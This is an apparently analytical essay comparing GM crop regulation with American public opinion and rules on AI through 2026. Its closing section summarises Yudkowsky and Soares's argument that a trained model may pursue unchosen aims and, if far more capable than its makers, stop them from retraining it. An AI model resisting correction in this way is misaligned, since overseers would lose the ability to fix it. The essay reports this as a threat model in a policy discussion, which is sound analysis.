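If stricter rules made GM crops safer, places with strict rules should have suffered less harm than places with lenient ones. An ideal test would randomly assign the same crops to strict and lenient countries, let people grow and eat them for decades, and then count the illnesses and the damage to wildlife. History is a poor substitute for this test because Europe grows almost no GM crops, largely because of its rules, so we can't tell from its experience whether those rules make growing them safer.

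North Americans have eaten much more GM food than Europeans, so researchers can compare the health of the two populations. They can also check which problems particular rules caught or missed.

### Disease in North America and Europe

The US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) makes the broadest comparison. Its committee found no disease that had become more common in the United States, but not in Britain or western Europe, after GM soybeans and maize went on sale in 1996. Some cancers had become more common in the United States and others less common, but the trends did not obviously change direction after 1996, and British trends were similar. Breast cancer had risen by similar amounts in North America and western Europe.

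The comparison with Britain, where people rarely ate GM food, suggests that GM food did not cause the rise in diagnoses of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. Among American military personnel, recorded cases rose from 1.3 per 100,000 in 1999 to 6.5 in 2008. Diagnoses also rose in Britain, and the increase in both countries began before 1996, when farmers first grew GM crops widely. Nobody was selling GM wheat, rye or barley, the grains that trigger the disease.

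Autism and food allergies also became more common on both sides of the Atlantic. The allergy comparison is rough because the National Academies committee had to use survey answers about children for the United States and hospital admissions for Britain. The committee considered these trends alongside animal tests and chemical analyses, and found no sign that the GM foods on sale were riskier than their non-GM counterparts.

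National trends can reveal only large effects. Cancers may take decades to appear, and better diagnosis can hide a small change or look like one. The committee acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect, according to the National Academies' news release. Still, if the lenient American system had let through a food that made many people ill, these figures should have shown it. Any protection Europeans gained from stricter food rules was too small to appear in the figures.

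The committee did find one gap, since tests before sale can miss an allergen that people have never eaten. A 2004 Academies report had therefore called for checks after sale as well, but nobody had taken any steps towards them by 2016. Such checks would be difficult because people eat many foods and doctors would struggle to trace a reaction to one protein.

### Séralini's rats and the trials that followed

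The best-known claim of harm comes from Gilles-Éric Séralini's 2012 study, published shortly before Kenya banned GM imports. His team studied 200 rats for two years, with ten of each sex in each group. Some ate NK603, a herbicide-tolerant maize, and others drank water containing Roundup. The team reported more tumours and earlier deaths in these rats than in the control group. The European Food Safety Authority rejected these findings within months, in *Séralini et al. study conclusions not supported by data*.

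After the first journal retracted the paper, another published it in 2014 as *Republished study*. In this version, the researchers defended using fewer than the 50 rats per group that a cancer study needs. They said they had meant to extend a 90-day Monsanto trial, and that earlier work had pointed to liver and kidney problems. Their reasons explain the design but don't make the tumour counts more reliable.

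A later trial shows how unreliable tumour counts are in groups of ten rats. Even in a strain less prone to tumours than Séralini's, 44 percent of the females fed ordinary maize developed mammary tumours. If that were the true rate in every group, chance alone would leave about one in five groups of ten with either two or fewer affected rats or seven or more.

European governments paid for several larger trials. According to GRACE's *Final Report Summary*, the project began in June 2012 and ran four 90-day trials and a one-year trial of MON810, the Bt maize grown in Spain. GRACE started three months before Séralini's paper appeared, although AFBV (2018), a French association that supports plant biotechnology, describes it as a response to him. G-TwYST, a second EU project, did respond to the paper, and tested the same maize he had used, NK603, for two years. The table gives the longest trial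 in each project. The costs are for the whole project, and GRACE's include reviews of the scientific literature.

| Project | Maize | Length | Rats | Rats of each sex per diet | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Séralini | NK603 | 2 years | 200 | 10 | €3 million |
| GRACE | MON810 | 1 year | 160 | 20 | €6.0 million from the EU |
| G-TwYST | NK603 | 2 years | 720 | 50 in the cancer study | €3.0 million from the EU |

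The figure for Séralini comes from Inf'OGM, and the others are sums of the grants listed by CORDIS, the EU's research database. AFBV and Inf'OGM, which disagree on most other points, both put the total for GRACE, G-TwYST and the French project GMO90+ at €15 million.

Researchers in the three projects did not attribute any harm to the maize. GRACE's researchers designed its one-year trial to have an 85 percent chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between groups (Zeljenková, Aláčová and colleagues, 2016, *One-year oral toxicity study on a genetically modified maize MON810 variety*). In two of the 90-day trials, rats fed GM maize differed from the controls in some blood measurements and organ weights, but the differences did not recur in the other trials.

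*Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019) reports that more males in G-TwYST died early on the diet highest in Roundup-treated GM maize than on ordinary maize. Pituitary tumours killed 17 males on the GM diet and 12 controls. The researchers attributed the deaths to rapid weight gain, which is known to bring such tumours on sooner. They thought of this explanation after seeing the result, so it is weaker than a prediction made beforehand. However, about the same share of males had the tumours in both groups, and females on the GM diet died less often than their controls, though that difference could be chance.

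The trial also had limited statistical power. If a disease affects 1 percent of control animals, a trial with 50 rats per group has a good chance of detecting only a 16-fold or larger increase. Doubling the number of rats lowers that threshold to ninefold. Toxicologists can test a pure chemical at doses far above human exposure, but they can't do the same with maize because rats that eat too much of it become ill from an unbalanced diet.

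Testbiotech's *Feeding study with genetically engineered maize NK603* (2018) accepts that the trial showed no clear harm, but objects that a trial of one type of maize cannot settle whether GM food in general is safe. This is correct, and for the same reason the trial does not support the claim that all GM food is safe.

These projects also tested a strict rule directly. In February 2013, the EU made 90-day feeding trials compulsory for new applications (Meyer and Hilbeck, 2013). GRACE concluded that such trials add nothing unless earlier tests of the plant have raised a particular concern, and that a general requirement was not worth the animals' suffering. Steinberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the longer trials. On this evidence, at least one of Europe's extra requirements made food no safer, though it may have reassured people who wanted the tests.

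### What a clean record can show

Nobody has confirmed that an approved GM food has made people ill under either system. Supporters of strict rules can say that the rules worked, and critics can say that there was little to prevent. Both explanations fit the record, because shops would sell no dangerous food whether regulators had caught every dangerous crop or no crop had ever been dangerous. American testing was voluntary, but companies generally did it, so there is no large group of untested foods for comparison.

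Crops that developers abandoned are more informative. In the 1990s the American seed company Pioneer put a Brazil nut protein into soybeans to make them better animal feed. University of Nebraska scientists tested it for allergy at Pioneer's request. Blood from eight of nine people allergic to Brazil nuts reacted to the protein, and Pioneer dropped the soybean. Australian researchers abandoned a pest-resistant pea in 2005 after it inflamed the lungs of mice, though a later study found that mice reacted in much the same way to ordinary peas.

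Pioneer's soybean shows that a genetically modified crop could be hazardous. But Pioneer found the problem under the lenient American system, with a test that any competent developer would have run. So the case supports testing before sale, but provides little evidence for or against Europe's additional requirements.

The rule of three estimates how high the rate of harm could be when no harm has been observed. If a share *p* of new crops is harmful and monitoring would catch every harmful one, the chance of finding none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 crops without observed harm, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 1 percent. If monitoring would catch only half of the harmful crops, this limit doubles to 2 percent.

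In *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*, Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth count 4,485 official risk assessments since 1992, all of which found GM crops no riskier than comparable ordinary ones. These assessments are not independent, so they don't justify the conclusion that fewer than about one in 1,500 GM crops is harmful, which the statistical rule of three would give for that many independent cases. Many countries assess the same crop, often using the same company's data. Developers also put the same few genes into several crops and cross approved plants to make new products, as Corteva did with its maize. An unnoticed fault in one widely used protein could therefore make hundreds of assessments wrong.

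Lubieniechi and colleagues note that the four main GM crops cover more than 98 percent of the world's GM area. If all the assessments amounted to only 30 independent cases, the limit would be about 10 percent. An assessment is also a forecast of safety, which is weaker evidence than a record of what happened to people who ate the food.

The safety record is more reassuring about foods already on sale than about new kinds of crops. Hundreds of millions of people have eaten the foods on sale, so these foods are very unlikely to cause a common, sudden illness. The evidence about a new kind of crop comes from earlier crops, and few of those differed enough from one another to count as independent cases.

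### Weeds and insects in British fields

The best experiment on environmental harm came out of the British dispute. In the late 1990s the government's wildlife advisers warned that herbicide-tolerant crops might let farmers kill so many weeds that insects and farmland birds would go hungry. The seed industry agreed to delay commercial planting while scientists ran the Farm Scale Evaluations, which cost roughly £6 million and covered beet, maize and spring and winter rapeseed.

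Researchers split each field in two and chose at random which half would get the GM crop. Farmers managed the other half as usual. The trial used about 60 fields of each spring crop, so differences in soil, weather and farming skill largely cancelled out. The team counted weeds, seeds and insects during the season and checked for weeds again in the following years.

The results for the three spring crops came out in October 2003. In beet and spring rapeseed, the GM halves had between a sixth and a third as much weed growth and weed seed as the ordinary halves at the end of the season. The soil in the GM halves held about 20 percent fewer weed seeds afterwards. Butterflies were scarcer in the GM halves of both crops, and so were bees in the beet. Springtails, tiny animals that feed on decaying plants, were more common.

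Maize gave the opposite result, with 82 percent more weed growth in the GM halves of the fields late in the season. Most farmers had treated their ordinary maize with atrazine, a persistent herbicide that the EU was about to withdraw. A later analysis found that withdrawing atrazine would reduce the advantage of GM maize but not remove it. The results therefore depended on which herbicide farmers used and when they sprayed it, rather than on the inserted gene.

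In March 2004 the government opposed growing the beet and the rapeseed as farmers had managed them in the trials. It approved the maize with conditions, and Bayer withdrew it within weeks because the conditions made it unprofitable. In this case a strict process revealed real environmental harm, and the government acted on it. American regulators had cleared similar crops without a comparable experiment, and American growers switched almost entirely to glyphosate-tolerant sugar beet soon after it became widely available in 2008.

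It is much less certain that British wildlife ended up better off. Farmland birds kept declining, since GM crops had never caused the decline. From about 2018, European farmers could also buy a sugar beet that breeders had made herbicide-tolerant without inserting genes. This beet might affect weeds in the same way, but it needed no GM approval and was not tested in a field experiment on that scale. This is a strong argument against process-based rules, under which regulators can examine a risk carefully in one plant and ignore it in another.

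The United States gives some idea of what happens without such scrutiny. Monarch caterpillars eat only milkweed, which used to grow among maize and soybeans. The biologists John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated that milkweed in the Midwest fell by 58 percent between 1999 and 2010, as farmers sprayed the weedkiller glyphosate on crops engineered to tolerate it. Biologists disagree about how much this contributed to the monarch's decline, because the butterflies also suffer from bad weather and losses during migration.

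### Pesticides, yields and resistant weeds

Keeping GM crops out can also harm the environment, because some of them reduce pesticide use. Klümper and Qaim's 2014 review of 147 studies found that, besides raising yields and profits, GM crops had reduced the quantity of pesticide used by 37 percent on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from insect-resistant crops.

| Change compared with ordinary crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
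|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% | +9% |
| Quantity of pesticide | −42% | +2%, possibly chance |

Many of the studies compared farmers who had adopted GM seed with farmers who had not, and the adopters may have been more skilled. National figures are also less impressive. *GM crops are neither 'a panacea' nor 'monsters'* (Johnston, 2016) reports the National Academies' view that the crops "don't seem to increase yields". The Academies' committee had found no clear sign that American yields rose faster after GM seed arrived. This is compatible with the gains in the farm studies, because a Bt crop prevents losses where insects are bad and farmers lack good sprays, which is more common in India than in Iowa, and ordinary breeding was already raising American yields every year.

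Estimates of the effect on pesticide use vary as much. Lubieniechi and colleagues cite an estimate that GM crops reduced worldwide pesticide use by 7.2 percent between 1996 and 2020, much less than the 37 percent. Edward Perry and colleagues used American survey data from 1998 to 2011 and found that growers of insect-resistant maize used about 11 percent less insecticide than other maize growers, and that growers of glyphosate-tolerant soybeans used 28 percent more herbicide than other soybean growers. The weight of pesticide used is a crude measure of harm, though, because some herbicides are far more toxic than others.

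Part of the increase in herbicide use came from resistant weeds. When farmers spray the same herbicide every year, the few weeds that survive produce the next generation. In 2000 farmers in Delaware found glyphosate-resistant horseweed in soybeans. A few years later resistance appeared in Georgia's Palmer amaranth, a weed that can outgrow cotton and jam harvesting machines. The EPA had required refuges to slow insect resistance to Bt crops, but it required nothing comparable for glyphosate.

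Companies responded with crops that also tolerate older herbicides such as dicamba, which can evaporate after spraying and drift onto neighbouring fields. In 2017 state weed scientists estimated that it had damaged about 1.5 million hectares of American soybeans that did not tolerate it. Federal courts struck down the EPA's approvals for spraying dicamba on the tolerant crops in 2020 and again in 2024. The crop damage occurred under lenient rules, and farmers who had not bought the new seed suffered much of it.

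But Europe still has resistant weeds, even though its strict rules on GM crops avoided one cause of resistance. In England, black-grass, a weed of wheat fields, has evolved resistance to several other herbicides because farmers relied too heavily on a few chemicals. Researchers put the cost at about £400 million a year.

Herbicides also complicate the claim that GM crops have harmed nobody's health, because that claim covers only eating the food. The National Academies note that official bodies disagree about the herbicide glyphosate. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency called it probably carcinogenic, while EFSA judged it unlikely to cause cancer. The economists Mateus Dias, Rudi Rocha and Rodrigo Soares studied Brazilian districts that received water from areas where GM soybeans were spreading. They linked glyphosate to about 500 additional infant deaths a year, a harm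 that a food safety test would not detect. They compared places over time instead of running an experiment, so something else about the spread of soybeans may explain part of the increase.

In a 2024 review in Science, Frederik Noack and colleagues, including Qaim, concluded that concern about direct environmental effects of GM crops had declined. The review found mixed results for wildlife, forests and human health, depending on the trait and the region. The larger effects come from changes in farming, such as what farmers spray and how much land they clear. If that is right, rules that concentrate on the inserted gene miss the larger effects. Europe's 2001 directive does cover indirect effects, which gives it an advantage over the American system, at least as written.

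### StarLink, stray rice and stray wheat

StarLink, the feed maize that campaigners found in taco shells in 2000, came from the European company Aventis. The EPA had not approved it for food because its insect-killing protein broke down slowly in digestion tests, a possible sign that it could cause allergies. Keeping it out of food depended on farmers and grain dealers separating it from other maize, and they failed, even though StarLink was grown on less than half a percent of American maize land.

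Twenty-eight people reported symptoms that could have been an allergic reaction. Government scientists tested blood from 17 of them and found no sign of allergy to the protein, although the test could not rule it out completely. The financial damage was much clearer. The economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith estimated that the contamination lowered American maize prices by nearly 7 percent for at least a year, and farmers later won a settlement of $110 million. The EPA stopped approving crops only for animal feed if they could also end up in human food.

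The next large case involved a crop that was not on sale. Bayer's LibertyLink rice tolerates the herbicide glufosinate, and field trials of one version had ended in 2001. In January 2006 an export customer of Riceland Foods, an Arkansas rice company, found GM material in a shipment, and tests later identified it as the unapproved rice. After the US government announced the discovery in August, Japan stopped buying American long-grain rice and the EU required tests on shipments. Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay farmers $750 million. Federal investigators never established how the rice had escaped.

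The Oregon case began in 2013, when a farmer sprayed glyphosate on an empty field and noticed that some wheat plants survived. Scientists at Oregon State University tested the plants and identified them as Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant wheat, which the company had last tested in the state in 2001 and shelved in 2004. Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases. Monsanto settled with growers for about $2.4 million, and investigators again could not explain the escape.

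A customer, a farmer and a campaign group found these crops before any regulator did. In December 2005 the US Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported that the department often did not know exactly where approved field trials were or what happened to the plants afterwards. Closer supervision of trials might well have prevented some escapes. Europe's stricter system has had failures too. In 2010 an unapproved BASF potato turned up in Swedish fields of Amflora, the starch potato the EU had approved.

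Nobody confirmed an illness in any of these cases, and US officials judged the stray rice and wheat safe to eat. Farmers lost money mainly because foreign buyers refused even traces of unapproved crops, so the settlements reflect trade rules more than biological danger. But strict importers gave exporters a reason to test their grain, and without those tests the rice might have gone unnoticed for years. A more dangerous plant could have escaped the same way.

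## The AI backlash up to December 2026 and the rules it has produced

Campaigners against GM crops pressured supermarkets, while US campaigners against AI have concentrated on data centres, the buildings where companies train and run their models. Polls also show widespread worry about jobs and human survival, but by December 2026 these worries had produced few binding rules.

### Opinion in the polls

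More Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five random-sample surveys that Roser (2026) compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, though the gap varied with the wording. The Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited, more concerned or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also offers a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 percent chose. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* covers AI's effect on the country over the next ten years. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had people choose between more harm and more good in their own daily lives, and a far larger share gave a positive answer.

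| Poll in 2026 | What people judged | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Growing use of AI in daily life | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | Harm or good overall | 39% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June and July | Effect on the country over ten years | 42% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Effect on their own daily lives | 53% | 34% |

Most of this hostility is older than the campaign against data centres. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has hardly changed since. In Gallup's surveys, the share with a negative view of AI fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then returned to 39 percent. Among adults under 30,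 however, concern in Pew's surveys rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026.

About two thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent said so in a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that another 27 percent considered the pace about right and 8 percent found it too slow. Pew had found almost the same share, 63 percent, in February, even though respondents could say they were not sure.

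Fear of extinction looks much more common in some polls than in others. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. But people can be somewhat concerned about something they think is very unlikely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll that asked about likelihood. Only 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. That poll ended in early June, before the warnings about rogue AI agents that preceded Quinnipiac's September poll, so AI may since have become a higher priority. But the warnings did not make people much more negative about AI in general. In March, Quinnipiac found that 55 percent expected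 AI to do more harm than good, and in September it found that 53 percent did.

Quinnipiac's respondents were also more worried about people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent). Given four options for the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

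Americans strongly support regulating AI but have little faith in the people who would carry it out. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 percent of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

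The parties' voters are moving apart, though. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry has risen from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent now, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent.

### Rising use and regional differences

Americans are using AI more even though many dislike it. Pew found that about half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although it changed its question in between. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 percent between April and November 2025.

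Unlike the first GM foods, AI has a benefit that many users can see. Thirty percent of Americans told Pew that chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5 percent thought they hurt it. But a visible benefit does not seem to be enough to make people accept a technology. Adults under 30, who stand out for their use of AI, are also the most likely to expect it to harm society.

Hostility to AI is much weaker in many other countries. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes similar Western worry in a Gallup survey of 37 countries. In 34 of them, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).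 People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

### The campaign against data centres

Opposition to AI became an organised campaign mainly where companies wanted to build data centres. In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48 percent of all adults were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Quinnipiac found 65 percent opposed in March. The main reasons were electricity costs, at 72 percent, and water use, at 64 percent (Texas Scorecard, 2026, *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*).

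A Politico poll from early 2026 gave a very different result, with 37 percent in favour of a local data centre and 28 percent against. Support fell to 23 percent if it would add $5 to respondents' monthly energy bills and to 12 percent if it would add $50, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Many people probably had no firm view then. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, found that opinion had worsened since January but many people were still unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them.

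Local governments had started to act well before the November elections. By March, more than 100 communities had adopted moratoriums on data centres and 12 states were considering statewide ones, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026). Sanders supports a national moratorium, so this count comes from an advocate. New York's pause on data centre construction lasts one year. Such pauses give officials time to find out how companies will use the buildings and what effects the buildings will have.

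On 3 November 2026 voters decided dozens of local measures on data centres, and the industry lost nearly all of them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) names Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win, which would make the result 40 of 41. Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters passed 46 of 47 restrictions. The most likely explanation for the higher total is that Newsweek included a few measures that CNBC left out.

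Either count overstates how uniformly Americans oppose data centres, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where local opposition is already strong. The measures also concerned buildings, so a voter could support one because of electricity prices and have no opinion about whether AI models are safe.

People in the AI industry, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into electing friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress anyway. Giella calls opposition to data centres a major driver of votes, but voters trusted the two parties about equally on AI, so it is hard to credit the issue with the Democratic victory.

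### Bills to halt construction or ban superintelligence

Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. The bill would stop the construction and expansion of data centres until national law ensures that:

- AI is safe and effective;
- workers share the economic gains;
- AI does not raise utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment.

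It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable safeguards.

Congress would have to satisfy all three conditions, so proof that AI models were safe would not alone restart construction. The European governments that halted GM approvals had asked only for rules on labelling and traceability. Agreeing on how to share the gains from AI would be much harder than agreeing on those rules.

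The sponsors also describe the safety condition in different ways. Sanders's office lists "the future of humanity" among the things at risk. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) replaces that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability", although Ocasio-Cortez's own statement mentions "existential harm". The House version had nine cosponsors in June.

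After the election, a group of House Democrats and newly elected members again called for the moratorium at a press conference on 17 November hosted by Food & Water Watch, an environmental group. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine complained about energy prices, the electricity grid, pollution and health, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that decides how bills reach the House floor, also spoke.

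Some Republicans have supported halts too, mostly at state level. Oklahoma state senator Kendal Sacchieri, for example, proposed one that would last until November 2029. The national bill would have to start again when the new Congress meets in January 2027. If Congress passed it, President Trump, whose administration promotes data centres, could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

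Sanders has also sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit the development of AI that surpasses human abilities. The bill would restrict the models themselves, whereas the moratorium would let companies keep training new ones in their existing data centres. The bill's effect on safety researchers would depend on where it draws the line between today's models and superintelligence, and on whether it exempts their work. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and also asked for legislation to pause advanced AI.

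Other proposals fall short of a ban. Several lawmakers want to require emergency shutdown mechanisms for advanced systems. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called in September for "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime", as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports.

### The Senate vote that left states free to regulate

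In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a weaker version, then abandoned it because it could still have blocked laws protecting children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

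Public hostility to technology companies made the ban easier to defeat, as Leicht argues, but state officials also had a strong motive to oppose it because it would have limited their powers. The debate was mostly about children, artists and consumers, but its outcome mattered for the safety of frontier models because the ban would have threatened the state laws that followed.

### State laws on frontier models

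California's SB 53 grew out of a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. State senator Scott Wiener drew on their June 2025 report for SB 53, which Newsom signed that September with Anthropic's endorsement. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who raise safety concerns.

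New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. State legislators passed a tougher version in June 2025, technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

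Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls this the first such requirement in any state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits make the law stronger than the other two, because outsiders cannot tell from a company's published framework whether the company follows it.

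None of these laws sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training a model. They mainly give officials and the public information, much as Europe's monitoring rules for GM crops do.

### Federal testing and Europe's delay

The federal government has moved towards testing models before release, with little public involvement. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now face a licensing system in practice.

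In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't judge how good the tests are. EFSA, by comparison, published its assessment of Corteva's maize.

The European Union has meanwhile given companies more time to comply with its AI Act. The Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay. Officials also argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay went ahead even though Europeans are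 among the publics most nervous about AI.

The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. It followed an outcry in January, after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of women and children. In this case public anger did lead to a rule within a year, and anybody could understand the harm.

### What the measures target and who drove them

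The table sorts the measures by their main target. Public pressure counts as large if voters decided the measure or politicians were responding to a visible campaign, and as small if experts, officials or companies largely shaped it. These ratings are judgements, and the one for Illinois is the least certain because it rests mainly on how closely the law resembles the other two.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main target | Public pressure |
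|---|---|---|---|
| November ballot measures | Nearly all restrictions passed | Local costs | Large |
| Local moratoriums | More than 100 adopted by March | Local costs | Large |
| New York construction pause | One year | Local costs | Large |
| State moratorium bills | 12 states considering them in March | Local costs | Large |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Bill | All three | Large |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Dangerous model behaviour | Medium, alongside scientists' warnings |
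| Emergency shutdown bills | Bills | Dangerous model behaviour | Medium |
| Senate vote on state AI laws | Ban removed in 2025 | Jobs and rights | Medium, alongside state officials |
| California SB 53 | In force | Dangerous model behaviour | Small |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Dangerous model behaviour | Small |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027 | Dangerous model behaviour | Probably small |
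| Federal testing framework | Voluntary | Dangerous model behaviour | Small |
| EU delay for high-risk systems | In force | Jobs and rights, with weaker protection for now | Small |
| EU ban on fake nude apps | In force | Jobs and rights | Large |

Public pressure has so far produced rules about data centres. The rules about dangerous models came from specialists, officials and companies, and public pressure has not been the main cause of any adopted measure aimed mainly at dangerous model behaviour. The bill to ban superintelligence comes closest, but it has not been passed.

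Eighty-six percent of Americans favour independent safety standards, so lack of public support does not explain this. A better explanation is that opponents of a data centre can press a town to refuse a building permit or hold a vote, but a town has no say over what a company trains. Opponents of GM crops also succeeded where a few supermarket chains or a minority of governments could give them what they wanted. Electricity bills help opponents of data centres too, because they give people who rarely think about AI a reason to vote.

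The sorting may understate the public's influence on the laws about models. Politicians read polls, and a company may accept a mild law because it fears a harsher one. But Newsom and Hochul signed their laws in 2025, before most of the local moratoriums and about a year before the November ballots, so the campaign against data centres can't have been the main cause. Hostile public opinion, already widespread by 2023, is a more plausible influence.

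The next Congress could change the pattern by passing a testing law like the one Van Hollen wants. If it did so after a campaign that made model safety an election issue, public pressure would have produced a national safety rule for the first time. AI company leaders and employees who have called for a slowdown might help it pass, but their support would make it harder to tell how much the public had contributed.

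## The case that a backlash would help alignment work

Public pressure has so far restricted data centres more than the models they run, but some people who fear that humans will lose control of AI want the backlash to grow. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to stop companies training more powerful general models until someone can show such models are safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, make a bleaker argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

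Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because training rewards high scores, a model can end up pursuing aims that nobody chose. People can notice this in a weak model and retrain it. A model much more capable than its makers could stop them from retraining it, so nobody would get to learn from the first serious failure. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers are nowhere near solving this problem. They want an international treaty under which anyone with more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 would have to accept monitoring.

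Other writers on AI safety hope only that public hostility will slow companies down. Voters rarely design good laws, but they are quite good at stopping projects such as pipelines. A company that expects trouble from town councils, state attorneys general and journalists has a reason to be careful even if no bill passes.

A backlash might help alignment work by delaying dangerous systems, by making developers prove that their models are safe, by protecting employees who raise concerns, or by bringing in public money for independent testing. Each of these claims could be true without the others.

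### More time before dangerous systems exist

Some alignment research takes a long time however many people work on it, because researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. A backlash that delayed dangerous systems by a year would give them another year for this work. They would gain less if the restrictions that caused the delay also kept them from the models they need to study.

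Yudkowsky and Soares support a halt, but they do not assume that researchers would use the time well. They would want one even if alignment research gained nothing from it for years. MIRI announced in early 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of its own alignment research, which it thought was very unlikely to succeed in time.

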